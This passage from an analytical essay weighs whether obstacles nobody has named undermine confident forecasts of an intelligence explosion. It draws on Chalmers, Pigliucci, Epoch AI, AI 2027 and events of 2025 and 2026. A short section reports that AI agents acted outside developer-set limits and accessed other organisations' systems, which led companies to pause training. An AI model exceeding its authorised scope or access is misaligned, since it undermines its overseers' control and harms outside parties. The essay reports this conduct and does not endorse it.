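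Other methods give larger estimates of the gain. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI system read 5,305 records of work by seven METR employees and estimated how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but the researcher treats these as a soft upper limit and thinks the true gain in productivity was much smaller. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

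### Companies that stopped their own work

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their training and testing after AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. In some cases, the agents gained access to other organisations' systems.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, developers reward a system for successful actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several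 weeks.

In late September OpenAI announced a much broader pause. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training its latest models only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

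The broader pause matters more to an intelligence explosion than the shelved release, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to speed up its own research. OpenAI said its pause also covered tool use by its most capable models, and an AI system needs tools to write code and run experiments.

Epoch AI's 2024 study did not include such pauses. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, gives changes in "societal coordination of AI development" as one credible reason for a departure from trend, with investor sentiment and tight regulation as examples. That phrase could cover a company pausing its own training, but it is probably too vague to have helped anyone estimate the chance of such a pause.

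The AI 2027 group had described this obstacle much more clearly. Lifland and Jurkovic stated their assumption that there would be no self-imposed slowdown, and the scenario has an alternative ending in which the leading company slows down after finding signs that its AI system is working against it. According to AI 2027, the group also thought major government intervention was unlikely before a company had automated research engineering. The 2026 pauses were the companies' own decisions, and they fit Chalmers's category of disinclination.

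### How the lists compare with events

| Obstacle | In Epoch AI's list? | In AI 2027's papers? | When it appeared | What it delayed, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of memory and packaging | Yes | Yes | By 2024, and more widely from late 2025 | Some chip orders; total supply still grew 2.5-fold a year |
| Shortage of power | Yes | Only as a projection of demand | 2025 | Use of some chips, for an unknown time |
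| AI tools that slow down experienced developers | No | Some of the causes | Early 2025 | Tasks in one trial, by 19 per cent |
| Pauses in training and testing | No | Yes, but assumed not to happen | August and September 2026 | Some training, for two weeks or more; the September pause had no end date when announced |
| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Only as part of a wider slowdown | September 2026 | A release planned for October, for an unknown time |
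| Shortage of training data | Yes | Only in part | No clear case yet | Nothing known |
| Latency | Yes | No | No clear case yet | Nothing known |

Four kinds of obstacle appeared, counting the pauses and the shelved release as one, and each was at least partly on one of the lists. If all four count as listed, Laplace's rule gives a 1/6 chance that the next kind will be unlisted. This matches the lower estimate from fusion, processors, translation and driverless cars, but only because both samples are so small.

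Forecasters could have missed the pauses if they had read only Epoch AI's study, or the delays in connecting power stations to the grid if they had read only the AI 2027 papers. Reading both would have taken a few hours and left them with fewer surprises to allow for.

Two corrections that the AI 2027 group made to its own forecast each shifted a median date by more time than any completed pause in the table lasted, though neither reflected a new real-world obstacle. In May 2025, Lifland changed how one of the group's two models handled diminishing returns, which made its median date for a superhuman coder 13 months later. In December, the group disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before that milestone and had shifted the other model's median by about nine months.

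### Barriers that gave way

AI systems improved quickly on some tests that people had expected to remain difficult for them for years. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent.

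In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software around it. It scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of what it had seen. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. The gap between the two scores shows that developers may be able to get past part of a barrier without training a better model.

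FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems in an earlier FrontierMath set and expected them to resist AI for at least several years. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. But these corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

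Progress on longer tasks also kept pace with the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic had estimated that the length of software task AI systems could complete with 80 per cent reliability would double every 4.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months, although that estimate predates the pauses.

A forecaster who had listed AI systems' inability to cope with unfamiliar problems as a possible obstacle should now give it a lower probability. Ruhmkorff's reasoning implies that the catch-all gets a share of the probability removed. In the earlier example, ruling out obstacle A would raise the probability of an explosion from 0.5 to 0.625 and that of the catch-all from 0.2 to 0.25. But a test score would rarely justify ruling out an obstacle. Both tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can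 check, and the developer trial found AI tools much less useful on real work than their test results suggested.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the feedback. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a piece of work when it takes charge of it under human supervision. Yet Anthropic's system card from the same month, which describes a model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling in the rate of progress due to AI.

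The two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, people did the rest at their old speed, and every project needed its tasks in fixed proportions, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation leaves out Claude's help with the other 74 per cent, the time people spend on supervision, and the wait for experiments to finish.

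AI could also make progress 50 per cent faster, which would be an important change, without meeting the test of a sustained doubling. The system card is therefore consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback is real but not yet self-sustaining, and with a wide range of strengths for that feedback.

Both findings come from Anthropic's own measurements. The company chose what to count as a piece of work and as leading it, and it used its own models to make the ratings. If those ratings overstate AI's role, the true share is lower than 26 per cent. A steady bias would not by itself explain a rise from under 1 per cent in six months, but a change in the kind of work the company does might. The rise can't continue at that pace for long because Claude's share can't exceed 100 per cent, and the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate.

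### Short delays and distant barriers

The record of 2025 and 2026 is reasonably good evidence about obstacles that cause short delays at the current level of AI. Developers ran into shortages, unreliable tools and safety problems, and for most of the period found ways to continue within weeks or months. Anyone who expected an unnamed obstacle to stop progress by the end of 2025 was wrong.

Two years is a short time in which to observe a rare event. If serious unlisted obstacles appeared at random once every two years on average, a given two-year period would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The public record is also incomplete, because companies seldom publish accounts of failed research.

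Some obstacles may already exist but have had no visible effect yet. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can buy chips in about half a year, but needs one to two years to build a data centre and two to three to build a very large one with its own power plant. The growth in computing power during 2026 therefore partly reflects decisions companies made in 2023 and 2024. If builders ran into an unexpected problem with the largest sites in 2026, the effect on total capacity might not be visible until 2028 or later.

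Obstacles that lie beyond present abilities are even harder to detect. In the 1990s, another year of rapid gains in clock speed gave engineers almost no evidence of when those gains would stop. Similarly, an obstacle that arises only when AI systems run whole research programmes without people would not have appeared by 2026, when Anthropic estimated that people still led about three-quarters of the work.

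Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster had a reserve of 0.2, half of it for obstacles that could appear at the current level of AI and half for obstacles that could appear only near or above human level. She thought that an obstacle of the first kind, if one existed, had an even chance of appearing within two years. None appeared. By Bayes's rule, the first half of her reserve falls from 0.1 to about 0.05, and the second half rises slightly, to about 0.105. Her total reserve is now about 0.16, and two-thirds of it is for obstacles that could not have appeared in the past two years.

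## Do unlisted obstacles make confident predictions of superintelligence unjustified?

A sceptic could use unlisted obstacles to argue against confident predictions of superintelligence as follows.

1. Superintelligence will exist by a given date only if no obstacle prevents it or delays it past that date.
2. There is some probability, r, that an obstacle nobody has named will do so.
3. A forecaster's probability of superintelligence by that date should therefore be at most 1 − r, even if she is certain that no named obstacle will occur.
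4. The evidence supports a value of r so large that 1 − r is too low to count as confidence.
5. Confident predictions of superintelligence by that date are therefore unjustified.

Steps 1 to 3 are little more than arithmetic, so the dispute is about step 4. If "confident" means a probability of at least 0.9, any reserve above 0.1 is enough to make the sceptic's case. The forecaster with a reserve of about 0.16 after two years of steady AI progress could give superintelligence a probability of at most about 0.84. But someone who says only that superintelligence is more likely than not could accept the same reserve if she gives the named obstacles a combined probability below about 0.34.

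By this standard, Chalmers made no confident prediction of a date. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also listed bolder forecasts, including Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing. Chalmers was more confident of a conditional prediction, that there will be superintelligence if there are no defeaters.

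### Two conditional predictions

A forecaster who accepts the sceptic's argument might still make one of two conditional predictions:

- If no listed obstacle occurs, there will be superintelligence.
- If no defeater of any kind occurs, there will be superintelligence.

The prediction about defeaters is closer to Chalmers's. It sets aside everything that keeps intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, including obstacles no one has named.

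Suppose the forecaster assigns a probability of 0.5 to superintelligence by a certain date, 0.2 to a ban on AI research, 0.1 to diminishing returns and 0.2 to unlisted obstacles. As in the earlier examples, these possibilities do not overlap. The ban is a defeater, while diminishing returns are a structural obstacle because they remove the capacity itself. The table shows her probabilities before and after she doubles the figure for unlisted obstacles and scales down the others in proportion.

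| Unlisted obstacles | Reserve | Superintelligence | Superintelligence if no listed obstacle occurs | Superintelligence if no defeater occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defeaters | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| All defeaters | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| All structural | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| All structural | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

A larger reserve for unlisted obstacles always lowers her confidence in the prediction about listed obstacles. If the unlisted obstacles are all defeaters, her confidence in the prediction about defeaters stays at 0.83 however likely they are, because that prediction assumes no defeaters occur. If they are structural, the assumption does not exclude them, and her confidence falls to 0.63 or 0.44. For example, an undiscovered limit on how far AI systems can improve themselves would make the prediction false even without a war, ban or loss of interest.

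High confidence in the conditional prediction may also be a poor guide to what will happen. A forecaster with a reserve of 0.4 for defeaters can be 83 per cent sure of superintelligence absent defeaters and still think it will probably not arrive by her date. Prinz made this point when he wrote that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters. He suggested that people might destroy themselves first through disease, environmental damage or weapons.

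Prinz also proposed a defeater that few forecasters would list. He argued that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are simulated beings whose superintelligent creators will destroy us before we can threaten them. Chalmers replied that such creators would probably leave most of their simulations unobserved, so the simulated beings would pose little danger to them. About the ordinary disasters, he wrote "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that, absent defeaters, there will be a singularity.

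### How much the clause excludes

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci read "absent defeaters" as excluding anything that might get in the way. He heard Chalmers give the argument at the City University of New York in 2009 and attacked it the next day on his blog, Rationally Speaking. In the full text, which IEET republished, he recalls that someone asked Chalmers what defeaters were, and that the answer was more or less anything, human or natural, that could obstruct the development of AI. Pigliucci objected that without a classification of defeaters, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)."

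On that reading, the conditional prediction would be certain but useless. The probability that nothing prevents superintelligence is the same as the probability of superintelligence, so a forecaster would need to know how likely superintelligence is before she could use the argument.

Chalmers explicitly rejected this reading in his paper, published the following year, and included the kind of classification Pigliucci had asked for. Pigliucci's criticism may have been fair to the talk, but it does not apply to the paper.

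But because the line between defeaters and other obstacles is blurry, a defender could wait to see what stopped AI progress and then call it a defeater. She would then be making the argument that Pigliucci mocked. To avoid this, she has to say beforehand which kinds of obstacle would count against her prediction.

### The superteacher

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience applied Good's argument to education. Chalmers repeats the teacher's version in his reply to critics. Suppose people train a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher at all the activities of teaching. Training teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers. There would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which would leave present education far behind.

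Hardly anyone would believe this, even with "absent defeaters" added after every step. Chalmers doubts that any simple extension of ordinary teacher training would produce a superteacher. He also doubts the proportionality thesis for teaching. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. These obstacles are structural, so there would be no explosion even if schools had peace, money and enthusiastic staff.

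None of this appears in the wording of the argument. Readers reject it because they know what pupils are like and that people have trained teachers for thousands of years without setting off a similar explosion. Someone who had never met a pupil might find it as convincing as Good's original argument. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion are closer to that position, since nobody has yet seen AI systems design several generations of successors without human help.

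The parody does not show that Good was wrong. Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and this worked very well until heat stopped clock speeds from rising. As Chalmers says, a defender of Good can argue that designing AI differs from teaching in the ways that matter. She then needs evidence about AI design, because an argument of this form can be persuasive whether or not there is an obstacle.

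Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the symposium commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Since that was the most promising place to look for obstacles and the critics had hardly searched it, Dawid and colleagues' reasoning about failed searches gives him little support.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

A more general way to handle such doubts comes from work on catastrophic risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of an event, X, really gives its probability on the assumption that the argument, A, is sound. The overall probability is

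P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Doubt has the opposite effect on a very high estimate. Suppose an argument for superintelligence would justify a probability of 0.95 if it were sound, the chance that it is sound is 0.8, and the forecaster would give superintelligence 0.3 if it were not. Then

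P(superintelligence) = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82.

With the other figures unchanged, her probability falls below 0.9 once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 8 per cent, but it does not fall to one half until that chance reaches 69 per cent. So this kind of doubt can easily remove confidence without making superintelligence unlikely.

The formula also prevents the common mistake of assuming that a flawed argument has a false conclusion. For example, an American particle collider ran for five years based on a safety argument that turned out to have a gap. The physicists had reasoned that if such collisions were dangerous, cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that nobody would be alive to ask the question on a planet that had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. When they corrected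 for this, they still found the risk to be less than one in a trillion a year. Similarly, even if Chalmers is wrong about the proportionality thesis, people could still reach superintelligence by improving AI themselves, rather than relying on machines to do it.

A forecaster can estimate P(A) by considering the ways an argument can go wrong. Ord and colleagues distinguish the background theory, the model built on it and the calculations. If the calculations are independent of the rest,

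P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

With invented values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, P(A) is about 0.81, close to the 0.8 in the example. The programming error that the AI 2027 group found in its forecast was a mistake in calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old is an example of a mistake in theory. He calculated it from the planet's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat, but radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, was still unknown, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

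Unlisted obstacles can make an argument for superintelligence unsound. A forecaster who has already allowed for them in P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, should not lower the forecast for them again.

### One reserve or three?

Chalmers's argument has three premises: AI will reach human level, it will then surpass that level, and it will then become superintelligent. Suppose a forecaster gives each a probability of 0.95, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 0.86. She then allows 10 per cent for unlisted obstacles.

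If a forecast has three independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success before unlisted obstacles are considered, the probability that all three succeed is about 0.86. If each step also has its own independent 10 per cent chance of being stopped by an unlisted obstacle, its probability of success falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the probability that all three succeed falls to about 0.63. If there is instead a single 10 per cent chance of an obstacle that would stop the whole sequence, the probability that all three succeed is 0.86 × 0.9, or about 0.77. The first result is lower because three independent 10 per cent chances amount to a 27 per cent chance of meeting at least one obstacle.

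The higher figure is right if all the steps face the same obstacles, and the lower figure is right if each step has its own. The truth is probably in between. A world that couldn't supply enough electricity for one step would have trouble with the others too. An obstacle specific to one step might be that AI systems that learn from human work match the best people and then have nobody better to learn from. Both of these obstacles are now listed, but they show how undiscovered ones could be shared or separate.

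Once human-level AI exists, any shared obstacle that should already have appeared becomes less likely. The forecaster should then reduce her remaining reserve for unlisted obstacles. Failing to do so is one of the mistakes in Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy.

The number of steps depends partly on how the argument is described. The last premise covers a series of AI systems, each of which designs the next. Chalmers notes that a 100-fold increase in a capacity takes log(100)/log(g) generations if each multiplies it by g. That is 49 generations with gains of 10 per cent, and 7 with doublings. If each generation had an independent 1 per cent chance of meeting a fatal new obstacle, a series of 49 would have a 61 per cent chance of finishing, and a series of 7 would have a 93 per cent chance. Unlisted obstacles should therefore reduce a forecaster's confidence more if the forecaster expects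 many small improvements than if they expect a few large ones, unless the same obstacles threaten every generation.

### Does the doubt apply to every forecast?

Defenders of confident forecasts can object that any prediction could fail because of an unlisted obstacle. An unforeseen problem could keep a half-finished bridge from opening next year, but engineers are often right to be confident that it will open.

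Bridge engineers are right to be confident because few of the thousands of earlier bridges met fatal surprises at the same stage. The sceptic's argument needs a large reserve (r), the probability set aside for unlisted obstacles, and for bridges the evidence supports a small one. Forecasters have no record of earlier superintelligences, so they have to estimate the rate of fatal surprises from other technologies or less capable AI. They therefore cannot justify a small reserve in the same way. The bridge objection does not change the date or eventual outcome of a forecast, but it shows that the sceptic has to argue for the size of r in each case.

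The sceptic's reasoning may also be flawed, and Ord and colleagues consider this possibility for their own argument. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their argument was wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the overall estimate would still be about one in ten million. In the superintelligence example, a forecaster might give equal weight to her original 0.95 and the corrected 0.82. Her average would be about 0.89, still below 0.9.

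Confident disbelief is open to the same doubt. According to the singularity hypothesis, self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that this hypothesis is false. Suppose his arguments persuade a reader to give it a probability of 0.02, when she would have given it 0.3 without them. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the arguments are flawed, the formula gives about 0.08, nearly four times as much as 0.02. Anyone who uses unlisted obstacles to argue against confident predictions of superintelligence has to accept that unlisted enablers may also weaken the case for confident disbelief.

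### Other routes and more time

A better reply is that researchers do not depend on a single method. Chalmers describes four routes to human-level AI: emulating a brain neuron by neuron, artificial evolution, machine learning, and direct programming, though he doubts that direct programming will succeed. People might also enhance their own brains. An unforeseen obstacle to machine learning need not affect the other routes.

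How much it helps to have several routes depends on whether the same obstacles could block them all. Suppose unlisted obstacles have a 0.2 chance of blocking any one route. If each route's obstacles were independent of the others', the chance of two routes both being blocked would be 0.04. But if half of the 0.2 comes from obstacles that would block every route, that chance is about 0.11, and adding more routes could never bring the chance of all being blocked below 0.1. Chalmers concedes that every path to AI had proved "surprisingly difficult to date", which suggests that some of the difficulties may be shared.

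Other routes to superintelligence mainly affect whether it is eventually built. If machine learning stopped improving in 2028, AI companies could not switch to brain emulation in time to build superintelligence by 2030. Emulation would also get them only part of the way, because making a copy of a human brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers expects that emulated brains running at high speed could help find a method that goes further, but this would take more time.

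Chalmers's forecast allows so much time that a delay of a few decades would not make it wrong. This is a strong reply to the cases of fusion and machine translation, where the barriers mostly caused delay. It does not answer the sceptic's argument against forecasts with near dates. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano forecasts that AI capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. A delay of three years would make that forecast wrong.

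More time does not remove a permanent obstacle, and it gives disasters longer to occur. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe that permanently ended technological progress were one in a thousand, the chance of such a catastrophe within three hundred years would be about 26 per cent. A longer deadline therefore reduces the reserve for delays but increases the probability that a forecaster should give to defeaters.

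### Do unlisted enablers cancel unlisted obstacles?

Solar power grew much faster than official projections, and AI could also advance faster than forecasters expect. Unforeseen help can be sudden, as it was in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

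Unlisted obstacles and unlisted enablers can cancel out in a forecast near even odds. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance of an unlisted obstacle that would rule out superintelligence by the date, and a 0.1 chance of an unlisted enabler that would guarantee it. A forecaster who would otherwise say 0.5 still says 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. One who would otherwise say 0.95 must lower her estimate to 0.86, because an enabler can raise it by at most 0.05, while an obstacle can reduce it to zero.

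Enablers are therefore a poor defence of near-certainty about either a date or the eventual outcome, because they can barely raise a probability that is already close to 100%.

### Who has to prove what?

Pigliucci thought the burden of proof belonged to anyone who made a novel claim, and he accused Chalmers of shifting it. Thorstad agrees, arguing that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before anyone examines the evidence. He points to growth rates such as those in one of Bostrom's models, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Chalmers's own conclusion is much less extraordinary because his timescale does not require growth nearly that fast.

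Chalmers says that proponents have to make the case that there will be no obstacles or defeaters, and that opponents have to make clear where they think the argument fails. The demand on opponents is fair if they claim that the argument fails at a particular step. A sceptic who appeals to unlisted obstacles cannot meet it, because any obstacle she described would no longer be unlisted. She can reasonably offer evidence of how often comparable projects met obstacles that nobody had named, but without such evidence her doubt is as much a guess as the forecaster's confidence.

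In late 2026 the evidence from both sides was mostly about named obstacles. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the debate. The technologist Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that AI research has diminishing returns. On the other side, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Outsiders cannot check much of that data. Even if they could, proof that diminishing returns were mild would remove only one obstacle from the list and barely change the reserve for unlisted ones.

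Rules about the burden of proof also cannot be used to predict whether or when superintelligence will arrive. If nobody proves anything in a debate, the side without the burden wins, but a forecaster with no proof either way still has to give a numerical estimate.

### Confidence and precaution

McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that people should worry about other things, such as environmental catastrophe and dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that if there is "even a 1% chance" of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

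His point holds for any plausible reserve. If the chance of a singularity were 10 per cent before the forecaster allowed for unlisted obstacles, a reserve as large as one half would lower it only to 5 per cent. Hinton made a similar comparison in an October 2026 interview, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, saying that people would not board a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent risk of human extinction had no basis in science or research. That complaint would be decisive if the true figure might well be one in a million, but it matters much less if the dispute is over whether the figure is 5 or 15 per cent.

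Governments may also have to act before anyone can be confident that an intelligence explosion will happen. Chan and colleagues' paper calls an explosion possible rather than certain, but they warn that it could be too late to act once one begins, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reports. They want companies to report how far they have automated their research, governments to find ways of limiting very rapid progress, and society to prepare for an explosion.

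A small probability of catastrophe does not justify every precaution. Paying a hundred researchers is cheap, but slowing the whole industry, as Christiano thinks the world should probably do now, could be very expensive. Suppose a slowdown would halve the chance of a catastrophe and cost a hundredth as much as the catastrophe would. On average, it would be worth the cost if the catastrophe had a probability above 2 per cent. If the slowdown cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and setting aside some probability for unlisted obstacles could determine whether the slowdown was worthwhile.

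Confidence is necessary for bets that pay only if the forecast comes true. Imagine an investor who will get back 1.2 times her money if there is an explosion by 2030 and nothing if there isn't. She needs a probability above 0.83 to expect a profit. At 0.95, her expected return is 14 per cent. If she then allows a 20 per cent chance that something unlisted will get in the way, her probability falls to 0.76 and she should expect to lose about 9 per cent. The same allowance would lower the chance of a crash on Hinton's bus from 10 per cent to 8, which is still too high to justify getting on.
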